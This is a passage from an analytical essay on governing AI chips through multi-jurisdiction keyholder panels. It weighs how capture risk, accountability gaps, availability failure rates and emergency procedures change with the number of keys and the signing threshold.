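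Spreading keys also means giving some to less trustworthy people. Nine separate jurisdictions with one key each are safer than three jurisdictions with a 10% risk each only if the risk in each of the nine is below about 22%. At 30%, the chance that the panel is captured is 9.9%, more than three times as high as with the three jurisdictions. Excluding rivals can make each key safer, but it leaves them little reason to accept the panel's decisions.

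The best argument for spreading keys despite the risk may be that a narrow panel, even one that is very hard to capture, could control few of the chips that matter. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that lets one authority disable their chips remotely, and notes that nobody has designed the alternatives in detail. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites the researcher Lennart Heim's view that even allies might avoid chips with a remote off-switch.

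Spreading keyholders across countries also makes it harder to hold them accountable, although there is no direct evidence of this from Tor or AI. Nine keyholders in nine legal systems may have no court in common. If a job needs five of the nine to approve it and six approve a harmful one, each of the six can truthfully say that it would have run without her. Publishing every vote with reasons would help, but it would also show attackers whom to pressure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes giving civil society organisations formal seats in oversight, access to the logs and the right to challenge decisions. They could do much of that without holding keys.

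Finally, a widely spread panel may struggle to decide anything. Lun and colleagues note that ordinary faults use up the same safety margin as attacks. If each keyholder is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others, a panel that needs five of nine signatures will fail to get them in about 0.09% of attempts. The failure rate rises to about 5% if it needs seven signatures and 23% if it needs eight. If two hostile members always refused to sign, the seven-of-nine panel would be unable to act 52% of the time.

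Some designers would accept this. According to *Pirateship*, cloud systems built on tamper-resistant hardware often stop working rather than risk acting on a compromised instruction. Stopping is probably right for a new training run, which can wait, but not for a hospital system on the same chips. The panel would need a lower threshold for continuing essential services than for starting something new.

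An emergency procedure would be a riskier solution. If any three of the nine keyholders could approve a job in an emergency, an attacker who could cause an emergency would need only three keys. With three keys in each of three jurisdictions, any one hostile government would have enough.
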